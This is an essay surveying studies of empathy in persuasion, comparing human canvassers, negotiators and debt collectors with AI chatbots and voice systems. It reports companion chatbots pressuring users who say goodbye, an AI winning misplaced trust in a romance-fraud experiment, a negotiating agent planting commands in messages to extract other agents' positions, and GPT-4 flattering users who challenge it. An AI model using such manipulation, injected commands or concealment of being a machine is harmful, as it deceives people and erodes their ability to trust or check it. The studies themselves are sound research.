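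The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and these effects lasted. The listening made participants think better of the canvasser and think more about the issue, but it didn't make the conversation more persuasive.

This may seem to contradict the earlier experiments, but it fits them quite well. Let $s$ be the effect of the stories alone, $l$ the effect of the listening alone, and $c$ any extra effect from combining them. Kalla and Broockman's full conversation differed from their shorter one by all three:

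$$s + l + c \approx 0.06$$

Their experiment could measure only the total effect. Santoro and colleagues measured the parts separately and found that $s$ was positive, while $l$ and $c$ were too small to detect. Both results make sense if the stories produced most or all of the effect. Deep canvassing can therefore be effective even if one of its best-known components adds little.

*Can listening make you more persuasive* (The Varsity, 2025) reports that the researchers suggest people can like and trust someone without agreeing with them, and that a story persuades people by absorbing them. *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, a statement from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, one of the universities involved, similarly suggests that what a persuader says may matter more than how empathetically they say it.

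*Listening to understand*, however, reports four experiments, one using a video and three using live conversations, in which people who experienced better listening during a disagreement ended up with less extreme attitudes. They also felt more connected to the listener and reflected on their own views less defensively.

Attitudes can become less extreme without moving closer, on average, to the persuader's, though. Suppose two people rate a proposed tax at 20 and 80 out of 100, and after being heard out they rate it at 30 and 70. A campaigner for the tax has gained 10 points from the opponent and lost 10 from the supporter, so the average is still 50. Listening might still help a campaigner who talks only to opponents, but Santoro and colleagues did not find that it did on immigration.

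Listening may also be less effective at changing attitudes in political conversations. In *Harmony in Political Discourse?*, Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues (2025) found that high-quality listening consistently made people more open to those on the other side of politics but did not change their political attitudes. A persuader who wants a second conversation might value that openness, but the evidence that listening made people more willing to have one was inconsistent.

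The experiment by Santoro and colleagues is strong evidence against the idea that patient, non-judgemental listening makes a short conversation more persuasive. It is weaker evidence about cognitive empathy, because one reason to listen is to find out what to say, and whether the canvasser told the story was decided at random beforehand, regardless of what the participant said. Suppose a fundraiser listens carefully and learns that a man thinks her charity only takes monthly payments. The benefit comes from telling him about single gifts. If she had to give the same speech anyway, her listening might make him like her more without raising any more money.

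It also doesn't follow that a persuader can be rude without becoming less persuasive. A canvasser who doesn't practise high-quality listening can still be polite and answer questions, and the experiment wasn't designed to test the effect of contempt.

### Whose empathy matters?

The stories in these experiments may have worked by making voters feel empathy for an immigrant or a transgender person, rather than through the canvasser's empathy for the voter. Kalla and Broockman chose stories that they hoped would lead voters to consider the other group's point of view. But they say that their experiments can't establish the mechanism, and the stories might also have worked by being memorable or by making people less inclined to argue.

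Someone still had to work out which stories and questions would affect voters. Kalla and Broockman's partners spent about six weeks testing versions of the immigration script on people outside the study. One version asked voters about a time they had shown compassion to someone else. The canvassers dropped that question because they felt it produced less understanding of immigrants' lives than asking about a time the voter had needed compassion.

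This gives persuaders some of the benefits of cognitive empathy without requiring each of them to have much of it. The canvassers were 25 on average and had never done this kind of work, but they could use questions that others had already tested. They also did not need to have lived through the experience. The immigration conversations had a clear effect whether the canvasser was an immigrant ($d$ = 0.12) or not ($d$ = 0.08).

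A language model could presumably use a tested script too, although the storytelling and deep canvassing prompts did not help models in the British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The storytelling prompt called for personal experiences, which a model doesn't have. Kalla and Broockman's video suggests that a model would do better to pass on a real person's story. The British policy questions were also very different from the prejudices that deep canvassing was developed to reduce.

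Arguments had no detectable effect in doorstep conversations with voters, whereas AI was most persuasive when its conversations were full of facts. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The doorstep arguments lasted five minutes and covered a few talking points, while an AI could make dozens of claims. Attitudes towards a stigmatised group may also be harder to change with facts than opinions on a policy that people have barely thought about. And Kalla and Broockman first measured their effects at least four days later, by which time some of the effect of any argument would probably have faded. These experiments don't establish whether facts or stories are generally more persuasive.

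### Emotional appeals and warm wording

Even if listening adds little when a person does it, emotional language might still help an AI persuade. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Bots of Persuasion* with a chatbot based on GPT-4o that raised money for an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot had one of eight personalities, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The emotional versions told personal stories full of grief or joy, while the rational versions relied on statistics and research. After chatting for three minutes, each of the 360 participants decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

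Donations did not differ significantly between the emotional and rational versions, and the chatbot's authority made no significant difference either. People gave slightly more with the pessimistic versions, a borderline significant result, even though these versions put them in a worse mood and seemed less trustworthy and competent.

The experiment may have missed a modest benefit from emotional language, because people could not always tell the emotional and rational versions apart. When Genç and colleagues asked 193 other people to identify the chatbot's style, 74% could tell whether it was emotional or rational, but only 38% could for the version meant to be pessimistic, submissive and rational. Talk of dying animals probably sounds emotional even alongside statistics. Each personality also had only about 45 participants, and the money was not real.

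Studies of written messages have had similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) cites two in which emotional messages written by AI appear to have been less persuasive than messages based on logic. In the paper's own experiment, 320 people predicted facts about strangers, such as whether a student would pass a course, after seeing an AI's prediction. Some also saw an explanation written in a neutral, fairly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, but a more persuasive style did not meaningfully change the accuracy of their decisions.

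A warmer approach is to respond to what the listener has said about their own life. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had people debate GPT-4o for at least ten minutes on questions such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. GPT-4o started on the side opposite the participant's. A control group read a fixed statement and could search the web.

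Among the 73 participants who reported a change of opinion, the model's messages seemed most persuasive when they drew on the participant's own stories. People rated half of these messages as persuasive, compared with 34% of those that appealed to logic. But one participant who gave a good rating to a message that drew on their own story became more convinced of their original view.

The conversations had little effect overall. On a five-point scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points in the control group, 0.87 with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with one that had personal information. Neither chatbot's effect was significantly different from the control group's change. These figures include movement in either direction, so they don't measure persuasion in the usual sense, but they give no reason to think the well-liked messages changed many minds.

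GPT-4o changed its position much more than the participants changed theirs, moving towards them by 1.2 points on average, or 1.5 when it had personal information. Participants' emotional appeals and personal stories each shifted the model about 40% of the time, roughly as often as their logical arguments did. A model that gives up its case in response to a moving story may seem understanding, but it is no longer persuading. Testing a model that takes the story seriously and still explains why it disagrees would better show what empathy adds.

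### What models do without being told to persuade

Most of the experiments with persuaders use models told to change someone's mind. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied what models do when someone only wants information or advice. They turned each of 40 Reddit posts, on marketing, politics, mental health and explanations of everyday things, into a question. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then answered simulated users who replied in 15 ways, from venting to correcting the model.

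Gemini 2.5 Flash, itself one of the five models, labelled the persuasive techniques in 7,657 of the replies and found at least one in all but three. Logical appeals were by far the most common, appearing in 69% of replies, compared with 23% of 372 popular human answers to the same posts. People used negative emotions and testimony from non-experts more often than the models did, and they sometimes used time pressure or threats.

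The models' replies were warmer on mental health, where 53% offered encouragement, compared with 20% across all subjects. They also contained more praise and positive emotion. In one of the paper's examples, a student says that depression is making it hard to finish assignments. The model replies that it is really sorry, that more than 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode, and that demand for counselling on campuses is rising. The first part expresses empathy, and the rest uses facts to reassure the student and encourage them to seek help.

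How users replied affected the models' choice of techniques much less than the subject did. The models offered more encouragement when users vented, but logical appeals remained the most common technique with every kind of user. The models seem to be following general habits for sensitive subjects more than paying close attention to the individual, although simulated users may give them less to respond to than real people do.

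When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, they used logical appeals more often, in 77% of replies, and did much more to frame the issue favourably. But invitations for users to reflect fell from about 21% of replies to 4%. Deep canvassers, by contrast, ask questions in the hope that voters will state the conclusion themselves.

The audit counted techniques and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. It shows that the models' normal style is close to the fact-heavy style that worked well in the experiments on political opinions, so part of their success may come from how they already write. The same style could put them at a disadvantage when the listener needs something other than facts.

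### Does seeming empathetic make a persuader more effective?

People often agree more with a persuader they find empathetic, but the empathy may not be what persuaded them. In the donation experiment by Genç and colleagues, several factors were associated with larger donations. Participants who felt one point closer to the chatbot gave €1.00 more on average, and those who felt one point more empathy for the charity's cause gave €1.89 more. Trust and perceived competence were also associated with larger donations.

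But participants answered these questions after deciding how much to give. Someone who has just given €8 to a wildlife charity has a reason to say they trust it and care about animals. People who love animals would also tend to score higher on every measure, whatever the chatbot did.

The pessimistic chatbots provide a rough check. They lowered trust by 0.22 points and perceived competence by 0.37. If the link between these ratings and donations were wholly causal, at €0.97 and €0.92 per point, donations should have fallen by:

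$$0.22 \times 0.97 + 0.37 \times 0.92 \approx €0.55$$

Donations rose slightly instead. Pessimism may have increased them in some other way, for example by making the animals' situation seem more urgent, and this could have hidden a loss caused by lower trust. Even so, a chatbot's ratings are a poor guide to how much money it will raise.

To show that perceived empathy causes persuasion, researchers need to raise it without changing anything else. Suppose that listening raises a persuader's ratings by $a$, and that each extra point changes opinions by $b$. The effect of listening that passes through the ratings is then:

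$$\text{effect through ratings} = a \times b$$

In the charity experiment, ratings and donations were correlated, but none of the personalities significantly changed people's empathy for the cause, so the experiment couldn't test whether more empathy leads to larger donations. In Santoro and colleagues' experiment, listening improved people's impressions of the canvasser but didn't make the canvasser more persuasive. Either a better impression did little to change opinions, or listening had some other effect that cancelled the benefit, perhaps by giving participants more time to rehearse their own arguments.

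That is the best evidence on whether perceived empathy makes people more persuasive, and it counts against a strong effect. But it comes from human canvassers and a single political issue, and a good impression of someone covers more than their empathy. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is compatible with it. Claude was rated more empathetic than the canvassers and raised larger donations, but it differed from them in so many ways that the higher ratings may have had nothing to do with the donations.

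Persuasion may also depend on whether people think they are talking to a human. Marusich and colleagues cite research in which people trusted a text less after learning that an AI had written it. Genç and colleagues cite an experiment in which chatbots raised more money when people thought they were human. Neither finding is specifically about empathy, since someone who learns that a charity's representative is a chatbot may also doubt its facts. But expressions of sympathy seem especially likely to become less persuasive, because a program can't say "I know how hard that is" from experience of loss, as a widow can.

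This matters for the comparison with experts because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell listeners whether their partner was a person or a machine. An AI that had to identify itself might lose some of the benefit of its warm replies, but it would probably keep more of the benefit of its facts, which a listener can check. However, seeming human didn't appear to help much in those experiments.

### Must the persuader feel anything?

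Affective empathy can influence a listener only through what the persuader says and does, so a persuader that understood the listener's feelings and responded well would be just as effective without feeling anything. People already come close to this. For example, a tired fundraiser can respond kindly to an embarrassed donor even when she feels little herself.

The listening experiment offers some support. Its canvassers were randomly assigned to listen well or not, so the difference in their behavior can't have come from caring more about some participants than others. Participants still thought better of them when they listened well. This shows that people can produce convincing signs of attention on request, but it doesn't prove that the canvassers felt nothing, since they may have had some concern for everyone.

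Feelings could still help a human persuader. Someone who is moved by a listener's story may pay closer attention, remember it, and spend longer looking for a good answer, because concern can motivate the effort this takes. A model might get the same behaviour from its training. The experiments on Claude's emotion vectors suggest that internal states resembling emotions may also influence what a model says. Whether the model experiences those states is a separate, open question.

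The main objection is that listeners care about more than the words. They value sympathy because it normally indicates that the other person is concerned about them, and will therefore be honest, keep promises and help later. How much sympathetic words reveal depends on who would say them. The odds that a speaker cares, after the listener has heard the words, are:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{sympathetic words} \mid \text{cares})}{P(\text{sympathetic words} \mid \text{does not care})}$$

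Suppose 90% of neighbours who cared about a man's money troubles would offer sympathy, but only 30% of those who didn't care would. Hearing sympathy from a neighbour then triples the odds that the neighbour cares. If a chatbot would say the same kind words to everyone, whether or not it felt any concern, hearing them doesn't change the odds that it cares. The man may enjoy the words, but he has no more reason to trust the chatbot than he had before.

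This explains why labeling a sympathetic message as AI-written could weaken its effect even when the words stay the same. But the effect depends on whether the listener believes the concern is real, so this doesn't show that a persuader needs real feelings. A fraudster benefits from that belief for as long as it lasts, and so would a chatbot that passed for a person. The objection is strongest when the listener knows they are talking to a machine and needs to rely on it for something they can't check.

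Even if listeners had proof that a model had feelings, they would not know everything they wanted to know. An insurance salesman may be fond of a customer and still sell her a policy she doesn't need, because he is paid to. She would learn more by finding out what he earns on the sale, or whether he has ever advised anyone not to buy.

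## In which situations could emotional understanding matter more?

Most of the conversations in these experiments were short, typed and between strangers. A customer buying insurance from a salesman, by contrast, has to sign and pay for a policy, and she may deal with him for years. She can bargain with him, they can hear each other's voices, and she may have arrived determined not to buy. Any of these differences could make it more useful for a persuader to understand what she feels, but researchers have studied some of them much better than others.

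### Getting people to act

Persuading someone to agree with a cause may take different skills from persuading them to do something about it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this with 14,779 British adults. In typed conversations of about seven minutes, AI models tried to get them to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

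Compared with people who chatted with an AI about something neutral, those who met an AI persuader were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. The second experiment also compared eight strategies, including these four:

| Strategy | What it told the model to do | Effect on signing, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mega | Use any of the other seven strategies, or none | 23.7 |
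| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Information | Give facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |

Providing information was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. People's opinions also changed more in the conditions where they felt they had learned more, but they were not more likely to sign in those conditions.

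The researchers found no correlation between a condition's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The first experiment had 15 conditions, so its correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55, and the second had only eight. The strategies also differed so little in their effect on signing that a correlation would be hard to detect. The information strategy's poor performance is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned the strategies at random.

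If facts matter less for action, understanding the listener may help more. The conversations affected signing mostly among people who already supported the petition. These people don't need convincing, but they may be busy, doubt that a signature achieves anything, or dislike giving out their email address. A persuader who worked out which of these was stopping someone could deal with it directly.

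The experiment gives this idea only slight support. The planning strategy, which asks someone when and how she will sign, requires little insight into her feelings, and it worked almost as well as any other. Another strategy used vivid images to arouse empathy and outrage, but it did no better than commitment escalation, and stirring a listener's feelings is different from reading them. The mega strategy let the model choose techniques to suit the listener and beat the planning strategy by 2.5 points, though part of that lead may have come from using several techniques.

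Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had no human persuaders for comparison. The closest test against experts is still the donation experiment, in which Claude raised about three times as much as professional canvassers. Participants in both experiments could agree without giving up much. Persuading someone to change their diet or have a vaccination they fear could depend much more on their feelings, and neither experiment tested that kind of persuasion.

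### Trust that builds over time

Emotional understanding could matter more in long relationships. A salesman who sees a customer every year can learn what worries her, and she can learn whether he keeps his word. There appears to be no controlled experiment comparing AI with expert persuaders over months. The closest is a week-long study of the trust that romance fraud depends on. In this crime, a stranger befriends or courts someone online and later steers them into a fake investment.

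In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people exchange messages with two partners for seven days. The participants thought both partners were human, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of them and the human partners with 18%. Participants also reported more emotional trust in the AI and sent it at least 70% of their messages. One man described the AI as "a very good listener" who made him feel understood.

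The result suggests that an AI can express empathy convincingly for a week, but it is weak evidence about how an AI compares with experts. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and did this as part of their normal work. The comparison rests on about 10 successes against 4, and the AI and human partners recommended different apps. Participants also had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying.

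Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside fraud operations, many of them trafficking victims. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did the early work of finding targets and winning their trust, relying heavily on scripts and manuals. Much of this work evidently doesn't require unusual insight. Inexperienced canvassers could likewise use questions that others had tested. Senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money, perhaps because this step takes more skill or because the bosses wanted to control the money. The experiment didn't test an AI at that step.

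Companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, use emotion differently. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had simulated users say goodbye to chatbots on six apps. On five of the apps, the chatbots replied with emotional pressure an average of 37% of the time. The sixth app, which was designed for wellbeing, never did this.

The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults who had chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. Each person said goodbye, received one of six replies, and could leave or carry on:

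| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 0.2 | 16 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 |
| Pretending to grab the person's arm | 1.6 | 63 |
| Complaining that it didn't get an answer | 1.5 | 55 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.9 | 42 |

The most effective reply made people curious, while the needy one, which seemed designed to cause guilt, was among the least effective. Judging by their ratings of their own feelings, people seem to have stayed out of curiosity and anger, not guilt or enjoyment. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

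Everyone in a group got the same line, so the chatbot didn't need to understand anyone in particular. Somebody only had to know how awkward it is to walk out on a person who is still talking. But keeping someone for another minute is a much smaller effect than changing their mind. In a further experiment, such tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, which would be damaging in a long relationship. De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually depends on closeness, so the needy reply might be much more powerful with someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year.

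### Negotiation

Negotiation studies provide the clearest evidence that understanding the other side helps. They also show that understanding what the other side wants can matter more than understanding how they feel. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008), business students negotiated face to face in pairs.

In one experiment, the owner of a petrol station needed more money than the buyer could pay. But the owner was selling to go on a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers. They could agree on a lower price plus a job if they discovered each other's needs. The researchers told some buyers to consider what the owner was thinking and wanted, some to consider what the owner was feeling, and the rest to focus on their own role.

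In another experiment, recruiters received similar instructions before negotiating eight terms of employment with a job candidate. Each term was worth points, and some were worth more to one side than to the other. The candidate could gain up to 4,000 points on the bonus and 1,600 on holidays, while the recruiter could gain up to 1,600 on the bonus and 4,000 on holidays. If they compromised halfway on both terms, each would get 2,000 + 800 = 2,800 points, but each would get 4,000 if the candidate got the full bonus and the recruiter got their preferred holiday terms.

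| Instruction to the buyer or recruiter | Station sales agreed | Owner's satisfaction, out of 7 | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on your own role | 39% | 5.0 | 5,515 | 5,446 |
| Consider what they feel | 54% | 6.3 | 5,092 | 6,619 |
| Consider what they think | 76% | 5.7 | 6,220 | 5,930 |

Negotiators who considered the other side's thoughts agreed significantly more sales, and won significantly more points for themselves, than those who focused on their own role. Owners were most satisfied when negotiators considered their feelings, but this did not significantly increase sales. The difference in sales between negotiators who considered thoughts (76%) and those who considered feelings (54%) could be due to chance. Recruiters who considered the other side's feelings seem to have given points away, although their own loss could also be due to chance.

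Galinsky and colleagues describe this as a contrast between understanding people and connecting with them emotionally. Their instructions don't separate cognitive from affective empathy that neatly, because working out what an owner feels is also cognitive empathy. A safer reading is that negotiators did well when they looked for interests they could trade. The researchers suggest that empathy may be more useful in disputes, where people often arrive angry and want someone to listen to them. The Glass Hammer's *When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart*, an article on later work by some of the same researchers, reports that each approach is useful in some situations, and that considering thoughts works better when success depends on understanding an opponent's strategy.

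The largest test with language models is a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). People from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which all ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with each other about 120,000 times. Another model rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth (including friendliness and showing empathy) and dominance.

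Warm agents reached more deals. When they did reach one, they got less out of it than colder agents, while dominant agents got more. An agent's average result depends on both:

$$\text{average result} = P(\text{deal}) \times \text{average value of a deal}$$

Warmth can raise a negotiating agent's average score if it leads to enough extra deals to make up for gaining less from each. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 80% of the time and gains 50 points per deal, while a cold one reaches a deal 60% of the time and gains 60. The warm agent averages 40 points and the cold one 36. If the warm agent gained only 40 points per deal, it would average 32, less than the cold one. In the competition, warmth was a net benefit in negotiations over several issues, where failing to agree wasted the most value.

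The instructions that did best across all the measures made the agent prepare thoroughly, including by working out the other side's likely priorities. The agent that claimed the most value for itself instead slipped commands into its messages that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions. Its success suggests that this information, which a perceptive negotiator would have to infer, is valuable. But the other agents rated this agent among the least pleasant to deal with.

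These results are limited because the agents' instructions differed in many ways besides warmth, and both sides were usually AI. Neither study tested a language model against professional negotiators. The competition also doesn't show that the warm agents understood anyone, since warmth here means expressed empathy. In other experiments, models often identified a partner's priorities and then failed to use them.

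According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), people can rarely stay very warm and very dominant at the same time, but an AI agent can do so reliably, even when the other side is hostile. An agent that sounds sympathetic without softening its demands might therefore satisfy the other side without conceding points. This is still a conjecture, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no extra benefit from combining warmth and dominance.

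### Voices and faces

In speech, tone usually shows whether someone who says "Sure, sounds great" means it or is mocking the idea. A voice system that ignores tone loses that information. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four live systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on three calls in which the voice contradicted the words. They ran each call five times per system, using artificial voices whose emotions human listeners had always recognised.

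| Caller | Sensible response | What the systems did |
|---|---|---|
| Cries while insisting to an emergency service that nothing is wrong | Check that the caller is safe | Ended the call in 20 of 20 runs |
| Sounds frightened while authorising an $8,400 transfer | Alert other staff | Approved it in 19 of 20 |
| Agrees sarcastically to volunteer | Don't sign the caller up | Signed the caller up in 20 of 20 |

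Three of the four systems could identify the distress, fear or sarcasm when asked directly, but they didn't act on it. Similarly, GPT-5 could name emotions accurately and still write poorly rated replies. Telling the systems not to rely on words alone helped with the frightened callers, and they stopped those transfers in 15 of 20 runs. It made almost no difference with the crying callers, and the systems kept only one of those 20 calls open.

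Some audio models also have trouble detecting emotion in a speaker's voice. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) tested six models and found that they did best when the words expressed the emotion and much worse when only the voice did. But *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) found that some models judge tone mostly from the words and others mostly from how the speech sounds.

Extra training on labelled speech can fix a good part of the problem. In *SpeechSense* (2026), it improved models' accuracy at recognising a speaker's attitude by up to 50 percentage points. The best audio model reached 57%, compared with 27% for the best model given only the text. This 30-point gap roughly shows how much the voice can add when the words are ambiguous, though the dataset was built around such cases.

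None of these experiments measured persuasion. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that 24 people who talked aloud with an AI persuader changed their opinions more than people in control conversations. Software transcribed what they said, so the model presumably persuaded them without hearing their tone. The experiment didn't include a human persuader who could hear it, so we can't tell whether that would have made a difference.

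*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports the closest comparison with a visible human. Its 5,198 participants chatted by text with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about immigration, watched a video of a human advocate, or received a placebo. The chatbot and the video both changed attitudes, with no detectable difference between their effects immediately or five weeks later. The study didn't test face-to-face persuasion, though, because an advocate on video can't notice a viewer's frown and try something else.

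Professionals clearly beat AI in one large field study, but the AI was primitive. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied phone calls to people in China who were late repaying loans. A lender randomly assigned some borrowers to human debt collectors and others to an automated caller for the first few days. On the first call that borrowers answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the automated caller, and the share who repaid that day was 18 points lower. Human collectors took over after day five and closed most of the gap, but a small part remained a year later.

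The automated caller sorted replies into seven types, gave scripted answers and had an obviously artificial voice. The calls date from 2021 to 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how a current language model would do. But borrowers were less likely to keep a promise they had made to the machine, perhaps because breaking it felt less shameful. That possible reason for the gap could still apply to a current model, even one that read borrowers' emotions better.

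Choi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that fits this explanation. Automated callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did, but when they began by saying they were machines, their success rate fell by 80% and people rated them as less empathetic. A current voice system that can pass for a person might therefore do well until it has to identify itself as a machine. No experiment appears to have compared such a system with expert persuaders, on the phone or in person.

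### People who push back

Unlike most listeners in the opinion experiments, consultants checking advice for a client have a special reason to scrutinise it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers analysed 4,339 of the employees' prompts, many of which questioned GPT-4's recommendation.

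GPT-4 tended to defend its first answer more intensely the more users challenged it. It began by adding statistics and other supporting information. If users persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, without changing its conclusion. After that, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, logic and the users' feelings.

This needn't involve much understanding, even though it looks like a persuader adapting to resistance. An apology is a common response to any complaint, and a consultant who has spotted an error in the figures wants a correction, not praise. The study also classified GPT-4's tactics but didn't establish which of them changed anyone's mind. Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer, in which case defending a recommendation is reasonable. Models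 don't always defend their positions, either. GPT-4o gave way more than the people who debated it.

Resistant or reflective listeners might require more tailored arguments than other people. This is a hypothesis, and a simple calculation shows why it is plausible. Suppose that each claim a persuader makes has a probability $q$ of addressing the listener's real reason for disagreeing. If the claims are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ claims does so is:

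$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^k$$

Someone who has barely thought about the pension age may have a common worry that one claim in 20 would address. A persuader can then address it by making many claims, without insight into what the person is worried about. The chance of doing so is 23% with 5 claims and 85% with 37, the number the full-speed AI made against the debaters.

Suppose a woman has opposed a higher pension age for years and has answers to the usual facts. Her real reason, which she doesn't mention, is that her father died a month before he was due to retire. If only one claim in 500 would be relevant to that, there is a 7% chance that a set of 37 claims would include one. A persuader who noticed that she kept returning to her father could do better with a single question.

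The existing evidence doesn't clearly support this. The AI's lead over human experts was larger among people who opposed a policy than among those who favoured it, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis might suggest. The lead was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, which fits the hypothesis better. But a low rating on a scale is a poor measure of commitment, and many of those opponents may have given the policy little thought before the study. A proper test would recruit people who had held a view for years, ask them privately for their real reasons, and show those reasons to only half of the persuaders.
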